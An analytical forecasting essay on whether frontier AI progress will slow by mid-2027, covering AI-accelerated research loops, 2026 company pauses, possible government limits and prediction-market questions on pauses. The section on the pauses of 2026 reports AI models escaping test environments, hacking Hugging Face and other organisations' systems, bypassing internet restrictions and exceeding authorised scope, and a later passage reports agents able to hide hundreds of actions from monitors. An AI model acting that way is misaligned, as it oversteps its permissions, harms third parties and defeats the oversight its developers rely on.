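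This is the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up frontier research, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that the index's bias towards tasks that are easy to check would exaggerate it too.

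### When the loop sustains itself

AI that improves AI research creates a feedback loop, because better models help produce still better ones. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains that this loop accelerates progress only if each doubling of the inputs takes less time than the last, even though each doubling is twice as large as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition on three numbers. Let *r* be the return to research, *u* the proportional rise in research effort when models improve by one ECI point, and *k* the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold (a rise of one in its natural logarithm). The loop sustains itself if

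*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

One extra point of capability raises research effort by *u*. In the long run this raises the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency by *r* × *u*, which adds *r* × *u* × *k* points to capability. If this gain is more than one point, progress keeps accelerating even when staff and compute stay the same.

With *r* at 1 and *k* at about 6.5, the condition holds if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 15%. To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, each point added about 9%. Each point of progress would then lead to only about 0.6 of another point. The true figure may be lower, because staff probably overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research.

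The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the economists' figures imply less than twice as strong. The choice of productivity survey could account for much of this difference. If we replace Anthropic's fourfold gain with the 1.4–2× from METR's survey, the loop would have to be about 4–7 times stronger. Naam also points to OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He wrote before METR's November report, and his argument that progress had not yet accelerated is now weaker.

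The staff polls in METR's report do not clearly meet the condition either. Self-reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If the two models are about four months apart, they differ by roughly 10 points at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, so self-reported productivity rose by about 7% per point.

The estimate of algorithmic progress matters even more. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The economists' estimate of 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining loop. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists described their calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. They also thought Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers could resolve more of the uncertainty by publishing how they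 divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

A strong loop can also weaken. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI helps improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but even making it free would cut the total by only 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend on the process that AI cannot improve. If November's high scores came from such a spurt, the frontier could fall back towards its old trend during the window.

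Progress need not slow just because the AI research loop is below 1, the threshold for sustaining itself. Such a loop still speeds up research, and research slows only if staff, compute and other inputs grow too slowly to compensate. Those inputs are still growing fast, so even a forecaster who agrees entirely with Naam has little reason to expect progress to slow by June.

### Whether automation could hide a slowdown

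AI-assisted research could raise the ECI by considerably more than the 8.5 points it would gain over the window at its old rate. With the 1.4× speed-up that METR found when it included other companies, the gain would be 12 points. If every leading developer matched Anthropic's 1.9×, it would be about 16 points. Some of this progress may already exist in unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three between July and October, although one may have since been released as Claude Fable 5.2.

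The same speed-up could cancel out a slowdown in compute. If the logarithmic growth rate of training compute halved, progress would slow by about 30%, not counting any effect on algorithms. A 1.4× speed-up adds 40% to the old rate, and if AI is responsible for 80% of that, it contributes 32%. With both effects, the ECI would keep rising at roughly its old pace. This comparison is rough because METR's 80% applies only to Anthropic, but it suggests that a forecaster could correctly predict a compute slowdown and still see the question resolve No.

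This protection would weaken if compute growth stayed low. AI agents need compute to run, and their ideas need more compute for experiments. Some algorithmic improvements also work much better in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms achieve nothing until developers have more compute. The real relationship is probably less strict, and companies will not exhaust their existing compute by June, so automation could hide a compute slowdown during this window more easily than over several years.

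Automation also means that progress must slow by more to fall below a low threshold. A gain of five points in 208 days is a rate of 8.8 points a year. Progress would have to slow by 42% to fall below that rate from the old rate of 15 points a year, and by 58% from a faster rate of 21 (1.4 × 15). If the AI speed-up then disappeared completely, progress would be noticeably slower than in autumn 2026, but the index would still gain 8.5 points in 208 days and the question would resolve No.

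But as developers rely more on AI for research, they lose more when they stop using it, as OpenAI did with its frontier models during the September pause. If AI raises the rate of progress by 32%, it accounts for about 23% of progress at the faster rate. If all frontier developers went without AI assistance for 90 days, it would set progress back by about three weeks, or 1.2 points on the ECI, even if people continued all other research.

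## Pauses by companies and limits set by governments

Shortages and harder research problems would slow developers, but developers can also choose to slow down, and governments can force them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in the second half of 2026, and in November both reached an ECI score of 174, the record. Another company pause before 30 June 2027 therefore seems likely, but it probably won't visibly slow the frontier.

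### Delays and promises before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to write fake news, and published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own version in August, so the delay kept the technology from others for only about six months.

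In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. No model beat GPT-4's ECI score during those six months, so someone looking only at ECI scores could have concluded that companies had paused.

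Anthropic tried to decide in advance when it would stop through its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to weaken the model or postpone its release. In February 2025, staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, and Amodei delayed the release for almost a week to run extra tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The tests found less danger than staff had feared.

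The policy has become looser since then. Anthropic originally promised to define its fourth safety level, including warning signs to test for, before it trained a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections in May 2025 before it had done all of this. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nine months later, it announced a six-week training delay that no pledge required. The company has done both less and more than it pledged, so its written pledges have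 been a poor guide to its actions.

### The pauses of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's summer slowdown began in July, after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

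On 7 August, OpenAI also paused any work on its unreleased Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, because it could not rule out that Astra could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Altman said in a post that the release needed "a little longer" (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities.

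OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. The company did not answer questions about when the two weeks had started, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By late October, Astra shared first place on the ECI.

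At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It had resumed most of this work by 1 September, when Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the next day that both companies had added automatic monitoring that can stop a model in the middle of a task.

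OpenAI's September pause covered much more. OpenAI stopped training a research model after it got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. It later extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The usual figure of 11 days counts from the incident to 1 October, so the wider pause was shorter. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the research model.

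The Straits Times reported that OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that it had resumed training. For three weeks, outsiders could not have known whether a question about a month-long pause should resolve Yes. Outsiders also cannot date the August pause precisely enough to say whether a window that opened in early August would have contained all of it.

OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The gap was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra had a record score by 19 November.

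Anthropic's delay of pretraining is different because no incident caused it. The company decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) than it could yet provide. It has moved dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to security, monitoring and related teams, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal.

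Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic announced the training delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although other news may have contributed.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, but gives no end date. For a question that closes in June, the hold matters more than the training delay because it affects public scores immediately.

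### The chance of another pause

New halts or delays in training or testing became public in August, September and November, three of the first 11 months of 2026. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 4/13 chance of at least one more in any given month, and about a 92% chance over the 208 days from 4 December to 30 June. Only Anthropic's pretraining delay clearly lasts a month or more. Counting only that case lowers the monthly chance to 2/13 and the 208-day chance to 68%.

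Formal agreements among several leading companies to pause are much rarer. There were none between 2019 and 2026, so the rule gives a yearly chance of 10%, or 5.8% for the window. The first two figures are less reliable than they look because they rest on a handful of security incidents within a few months. Another serious incident could cause several pauses at once, while better safeguards could prevent them. Still, the probability should be many times higher for a question that counts any announced halt than for one that requires an agreement.

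### Why a pause may not slow the frontier

Most of these pauses were too short to matter much. If every leading company had stopped all its work for 11 days, the ECI would have been about 0.5 points lower than otherwise, assuming growth of 15 points a year. Even if the whole frontier lost six weeks, as Anthropic will, the effect would be hard to see in the index.

The companies also kept much of their research going. During OpenAI's August pause, Astra work that met the new security rules could continue, and Anthropic is still running smaller experiments during its delay. Training methods found during a pause could make the delayed model better than it would have been if training had started on time.

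Lasting safeguards could slow developers more than the pauses do. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If all of a developer's work needed 20% more compute, and effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, the developer would fall behind by about 25 days (365 × ln 1.2 / ln 15), or one point on the ECI. That is about twice the loss from an 11-day stop. The actual delay would be smaller because monitoring covers only part of the compute budget, but the extra compute use continues after training resumes.

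The effect of moving staff can also outlast the pause itself. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. These projects may not have been research on new models, so the pause is weak evidence about frontier progress. Anthropic's transfers are a clearer loss because those engineers had been improving capabilities, and the company has not promised to move them back.

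When a company holds a model back, its rivals can still raise the best public score. While Anthropic withheld Mythos in the first half of 2026, other companies raised that score from 155.1 to about 161.7. Claude Fable 5 added only 0.8 points when it came out in June. The gain over the half-year was still slightly above the seven points that Epoch's trend implied.

Google kept releasing strong models in the autumn while its rivals were calling for a slower pace. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Freedom Bunker reports that Google claims first place for Neon on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. But that doesn't prove that Google would replace the leaders on a general index such as the ECI, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October and the two companies that had paused reached 174 in November. Anthropic's pretraining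 delay could not have affected either company's November models, because those had already finished pretraining.

How much a rival helps depends on how far behind it is. The table assumes that each company still releasing models improves at 15 points a year, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both start at 174.

| Who stops releasing new models on 4 December | Google's best score that day | Best score on 30 June | Gain |
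|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 166 or 170 | 182.5 | 8.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 170 | 178.5 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 166 | 174.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 166 or 170 | 174, unless another company passes it | 0 or slightly more |

If Anthropic alone holds back its models, OpenAI can keep the record public score close to its trend. The gain might be slightly below 8.5 points, because the better of two companies' models usually beats the best from one. If OpenAI also stopped releasing models, Google would need until mid-June to get from 166 to 174, and a question with a five-point threshold would resolve Yes. Two companies withholding models for a long time could therefore more plausibly cause a visible slowdown by June than a delay in pretraining could.

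### What a binding pause would require

For the best score to rise by less than five points, pauses would have to remove at least 3.5 of the 8.5 points expected by June, or 85 days of progress. If a pause stopped only half of each company's progress, because experiments and other research continued, all the leading companies would have to pause for 170 of the 208 days. These figures are minimums because they assume that every day of lost progress affects released models before the closing date.

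Companies will hesitate to pause for that long if they can't tell whether rivals are doing the same. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, and says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The complaint comes from *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published on 30 November. The essay proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold.

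OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also might not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

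The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor a model, which developers now do partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Brockman warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. If OpenAI keeps to its proposal, losing the ability to monitor its models could stop its progress even without a law, but the company has given no date or figure for this threshold.

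Outside inspectors could give companies more confidence in each other. In September, Amodei proposed that evaluators get offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let them in. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that agents inside OpenAI could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Verifying that a company has stopped a large training run may be easier than finding software flaws, but inspectors would have to know about all the company's computing clusters.

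Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei wants the government to help companies coordinate. Altman wrote on 14 September that companies do not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to start making AI safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He is probably right about measures each company can take alone, such as OpenAI's new practice of writing a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that a step is safe) before major RL runs. But a joint limit on the pace of development is much closer to what competition law forbids.

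Chinese developers matter less for this window than for a longer one. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the US companies stopped on 4 December with a six-month lead, Chinese models would catch up in early June, or sooner with a shorter lead. If Chinese models improve by 15 points a year, a pause without China would keep the ECI's gain below five points by 30 June only if the lead were longer than about three months. However, fear that China would catch up makes such a pause less likely to start.

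The calls for "pacing" have not yet produced such an agreement. Axios reported that frontier companies had joined in signing a *Pacing the Frontier* letter, but Siegler was less sure whether the companies or only some of their employees were behind it. Altman wrote in September that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. The Tribune reported in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* that leading companies were still releasing more advanced models two months after Amodei's first essay.

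### What governments could do by June

Governments can limit companies that would never limit themselves, but most ways of doing so are slow or affect something other than frontier training.

| Route | In force by 30 June 2027? | Effect on the best public score by then |
|---|---|---|
| Federal vetting before release | Possible | A temporary delay |
| Federal speed limit on development | Very unlikely | Large only if it started early |
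| California and New York laws | Yes | Little or none |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Little outside Europe |
| Limits on new data centres | Possible in some places | None or almost none |
| US–China agreement on the pace of AI | Very unlikely | Small, given the late start |

According to Siegler, the White House had a plan in August to vet frontier models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry standards body that would also test new models. If either system delayed every new model by 30 days, the ECI would gain about 1.2 fewer points over the window. After that initial delay, it would rise at its normal rate unless testing got slower or regulators blocked a model. One model failing its test would have little effect on the ECI if a rival's model passed.

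The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but that companies are free to ignore it. Trump had already resisted calls to slow down, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed his opposition among the main obstacles, along with competition and the pursuit of profit.

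Congress may become more favourable to limits. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the summer's incidents had already led to calls for new safeguards and drawn attention to the AI Kill Switch Act. In October, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to propose ways of pacing AI development that would combine action by the companies with government intervention.

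Even so, the new Congress does not meet until 3 January, which leaves less than six months. In that time, both chambers would have to pass a bill, Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto, and an agency would have to set the limits. Other AI laws have taken longer than that just to come into effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. The probability that a federal speed limit will be in force by 30 June is therefore perhaps 1%.

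Existing state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and frontier progress continued under it. The RAISE Act is similar, so it should make no visible difference when it takes effect midway through the window. A reported incident might still lead a company to pause, as happened in 2026, and the reporting rules could make such a pause easier for outsiders to see.

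The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses serious risks. Such a request could take a model off the European market before June, but it would not stop a US company from training the model or releasing it elsewhere, and evaluators outside Europe could still test it. A company might delay a worldwide release to satisfy European regulators, or it might release the model in the United States first.

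Limits on new data centres would take effect too late, because they would mostly delay sites due in 2028 or later.

The United States and China agreed in September on a hotline for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Amodei regards narrow bans, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as the most feasible next agreement. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. The two governments would have to skip the easier steps to reach a speed limit by June.

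### The dispute over a legal speed limit

Amodei wants a narrower limit than a pause. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop their successors without human involvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier-advancing model for research on the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it. He compares the wait to control rods, which slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

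Such a wait would probably have little effect on the ECI by June, even if Congress required it soon. Developers could still use their older models for research, so the loss should be smaller than the 1.2 points estimated earlier for 90 days without any AI help. The rule would slow developers more if each new model were much better at research than the last, which is the situation it is meant for.

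Amodei also wants a broader law on the pace of development. It could cap the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, or bar them from training or releasing models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second option, with an agency choosing the levels. He thinks voluntary action is a useful start, but that only a law can bind every company. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety.

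Some people who want a slowdown think risk reports and tests are too weak. Zvi doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead, AI offers great benefits, and developers can build it safely. A pause that included China would remove only the first reason.

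Zvi also objects to the "race to the top", Amodei's idea that a leading company can set good safety practices that its rivals then copy. Amodei acknowledges that leading also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's lead pushes rivals to move faster, its delays might slow the field less than they appear to.

Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competition. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the November proposals would lead to the largest developers writing rules that only they could afford to follow. He also objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

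A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October. A company lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding companies that follow the rules from lawsuits. Those positions make the accusation of regulatory capture less convincing, since a company seeking protection would usually want the opposite. The economist Alex Tabarrok also argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is public. But expensive rules could still favour large companies even if nobody intended it.

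Meta has been the least willing of the large developers to slow down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and as long as it opposes binding limits, companies that disagree with Amodei can carry on.

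## Market questions and bets on pauses and slowdowns

Forecasters and traders were estimating the probability of AI pauses well before companies began to announce them. In early June 2026, traders on one exchange put the chance that any of four leading developers would pause research for safety reasons by the end of the year at roughly 10%. OpenAI announced such a pause on 18 August. A market price like this means little unless the reader knows the question's rules and how much money was bet, and most questions about pauses have had loose rules, little money, or both.

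### Pause questions before 2026

One of the earliest questions opened on Metaculus on 30 September 2023, the month Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the question resolved No for all three companies on 13 January 2025.

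If the question had stayed open a few months longer, the answer might have been less clear. In February 2025, a staff warning delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost a week, though further tests largely dispelled the concern. Someone would have had to decide whether the delay counted as a pause and whether the warning counted as detecting a dangerous capability.

Another, stricter Metaculus question would resolve Yes if one of the same three companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. A pause of any length would count, according to *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a play-money copy of the question on Manifold. No company is known to have announced such a pause by the deadline, so the question should have resolved No.

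The Manifold copy of the question gave higher probabilities than Metaculus did. It stood at 12% when 57 people had traded on it and at 4% when 59 had. On Metaculus, 129 forecasters put the chance at 0.1% in November 2025, the lowest probability the platform accepts. Some of the gap may come from the dates of these figures, because a pause becomes less likely as the deadline approaches. A Manifold trader who agreed with Metaculus would also have had to tie up 96 units of play money to gain four, whereas a Metaculus forecaster only had to enter a lower number.

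The 0.1% forecast scored almost perfectly, but that does not make it reasonable. It was made with less than two months left, so it implied a chance of roughly 1% a year. Ten months later, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, which is close to what the question described.

### Kalshi's contract on a research pause

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade with real money, has a much broader contract called *AIPAUSE*. It pays one dollar if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses "development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The terms set no minimum length for the pause or size for the model, so taken literally, they would cover a team that stopped one small experiment for an afternoon.

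Kalshi's full terms accept statements from the four companies as well as reporting by *The New York Times*, but the summary on the trading page mentions only the newspaper. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* therefore describes the contract as effectively a bet on whether the *Times* will publish a certain type of article. Under the summary, a pause that a company announces on its own website might not count until the newspaper covers it.

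Traders noticed that the question was worded broadly. In January 2026, one called it weird because companies routinely pause development and delay releases over safety concerns. If Kalshi counted such delays, the contract should have traded close to its $1 payout.

ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* gave a price of 10% on 3 June 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gave 13% on 8 June. The rise is weak evidence that a pause had become more likely, because only $4 had changed hands in the 24 hours before the first price and one small order could have caused it.

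A low price did not necessarily mean that traders thought a pause was unlikely. If the *Times* has to confirm the event, the chance of a Yes is

P(Yes) = P(pause) × P(the *Times* reports it) × P(Kalshi accepts it)

where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A price of 12% is consistent with a 48% chance of a pause if traders thought the other two steps were each 50% likely. If they thought each was 90% likely, the same price implies about a 15% chance of a pause. Nobody can tell from the price alone which of these traders had in mind.

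OpenAI's August pause in RL and Anthropic's pause in some of its riskier RL tasks both closely fit Kalshi's terms. Under those terms, a qualifying event closes the contract early, so if either pause qualified, someone who bought at 10 cents in June would have received a dollar.

It is unclear whether Kalshi settled the contract this way, or what happened to its price after June. If the contract is still open on 4 December, that would suggest Kalshi has not counted the summer pauses as qualifying. Its price would then mostly reflect how traders expect Kalshi to interpret the rules, and would be a poor guide to whether companies will pause again.

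### What a simple count gave in June

The traders' June price of 10–13% was close to the estimate from Laplace's rule. If no company paused in the three years from 2023 to 2025, the rule gives a 1 in 5 chance of a pause per year, or about 12% for the 212 days from 3 June to 1 January. Someone who knew nothing about the companies' plans might therefore have made a similar estimate to the traders'.

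The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because other reasonable counts give quite different answers.

| Record before June 2026 | Pauses | Chance per year | Chance from 3 June to 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 2019–2025 | 0 in 7 | 11% | 7% |
| Years 2023–2025 | 0 in 3 | 20% | 12% |
| Months from January 2023 to May 2026 | 0 in 41 | 25% | 15% |
| Years 2023–2025, counting the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 in 3 | 40% | 26% |

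All four rows assume that the chance of a pause stayed the same over time. That was doubtful by June, because models were getting better at hacking and Anthropic had withheld Mythos for months. The first three also assume that a pause has to be more serious than a week of extra tests, which Kalshi's terms do not require.

The event happened within 11 weeks of traders pricing it at 10%. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one result cannot show that the traders were badly calibrated. The stronger criticism is that they seem to have priced a narrower event than the one defined in the market's terms.

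### Polymarket's October market on Anthropic

By autumn, traders no longer treated a pause as remote. On 10 October, Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) argued that these odds were far too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore because traders had real money at risk, but it did not state how much money or what would count as a pause.

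The market price was well above the base rate. News of a pause at Anthropic had come in only one of the first nine months of 2026, which by Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of about 18% a month, or 13% for the 21 days left in October. Traders had reasons to estimate a higher chance. OpenAI had resumed training only nine days earlier, though it had not yet told the public, and Amodei had spent September arguing for a slower pace.

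It is also unclear how Polymarket settled the market. No new halt in training at Anthropic became public in October, so No is the more likely result, and a 40% forecast would then have scored 0.16. Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November, so traders who had expected it to hold back may have been right about the company but lost money because they expected the delay a month too early.

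*24/7 Wall St.* also expected a pause of any length to hurt suppliers of chips and power first. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence about its suppliers, but it suggests that not every pause is a financial shock.

### Which events would have counted

The table shows whether each of four events in 2026 would count under five question wordings, as if all the questions had been open at the time. "Probably" and "Unclear" mark cases where someone would have to interpret the rules. The question in the fourth row comes from Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, which stood at 25% in May 2026 after only three people had traded on it.

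| Wording | OpenAI's August RL pause | Anthropic's August pause | OpenAI's September pause | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses a model because it detects dangerous capabilities (Metaculus) | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| A company pauses all training runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | Unclear | No | Probably | Unclear |
| A company pauses training on any model, or any AI research (Kalshi) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
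| A major technology company pauses or meaningfully limits AI development (Manifold) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Frontier companies agree not to advance capabilities for at least a month (Manifold) | No | No | No | No |

The word "capabilities" is the main reason the question in the top row is hard to resolve. OpenAI had found that its models could break into other companies' systems, which is a dangerous capability on most readings. In September, though, its model got around internet restrictions by exploiting a configuration error, and a strict judge might call that misbehaviour rather than a capability. Anthropic's November delay involved a model it had not begun to train, so no capability could have been detected in it.

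Size is no easier to apply as a criterion. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller runs continued. This looks like a pause above a certain size, but the company never announced a size limit. Its September pause covered its "most capable" models, which are usually but not necessarily the largest. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research while it delays pretraining, though delaying a run that has not started may not count as pausing it.

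The Manifold question on technology companies covers only those with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November, so its market capitalisation clearly qualified by the time it delayed pretraining. OpenAI was still private, so a judge would have to decide whether a valuation by private investors counts. Meta is clearly large enough, and delaying a product can count, so its decision to hold back Muse might have qualified if safety was the main reason.

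Only the last wording excludes everything that happened. Under Manifold's wording, even a month in which frontier companies release no new models doesn't count as a pause. Someone who sees the market's low probability of a pause without checking the wording could miss several real pauses.

A question's wording also has to specify who must act. Polymarket traders in July gave a 31% chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Such an order could bind Anthropic without slowing anyone's training. Manifold traders gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. That question covers only one day, so it is hard to compare with one about whether any pause will begin before June 2027.

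### Questions on the pace of progress

Markets on the speed of progress don't depend on what a company intended, but people can disagree just as much about the calculations. In Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, 16 traders bet on whether METR's time horizon would take more than six months to double over some period of at least four months before 2026. The market stood at 84%.

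One commenter thought the answer was already Yes because the horizon had grown by about 0.35% a day between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, a doubling time of 6.5 months. Another objected that o3 had been above the trend, so measuring from it would make progress look slow. A third checked whether each new record was at least double a record set less than six months earlier, and concluded that the question could not yet resolve Yes.

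The commenters also asked whether the question used the 50% or the 80% horizon, and how its creator would do the calculation. The outcome is unclear. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days later, so the length of the period was also open to dispute.

At 0.35% a day, the horizon rises by about 49% in 113 days, while a doubling time of exactly six months requires about 54%. METR's estimates for individual models are far too uncertain to separate these two figures, so traders could have agreed about AI progress and still chosen opposite sides.

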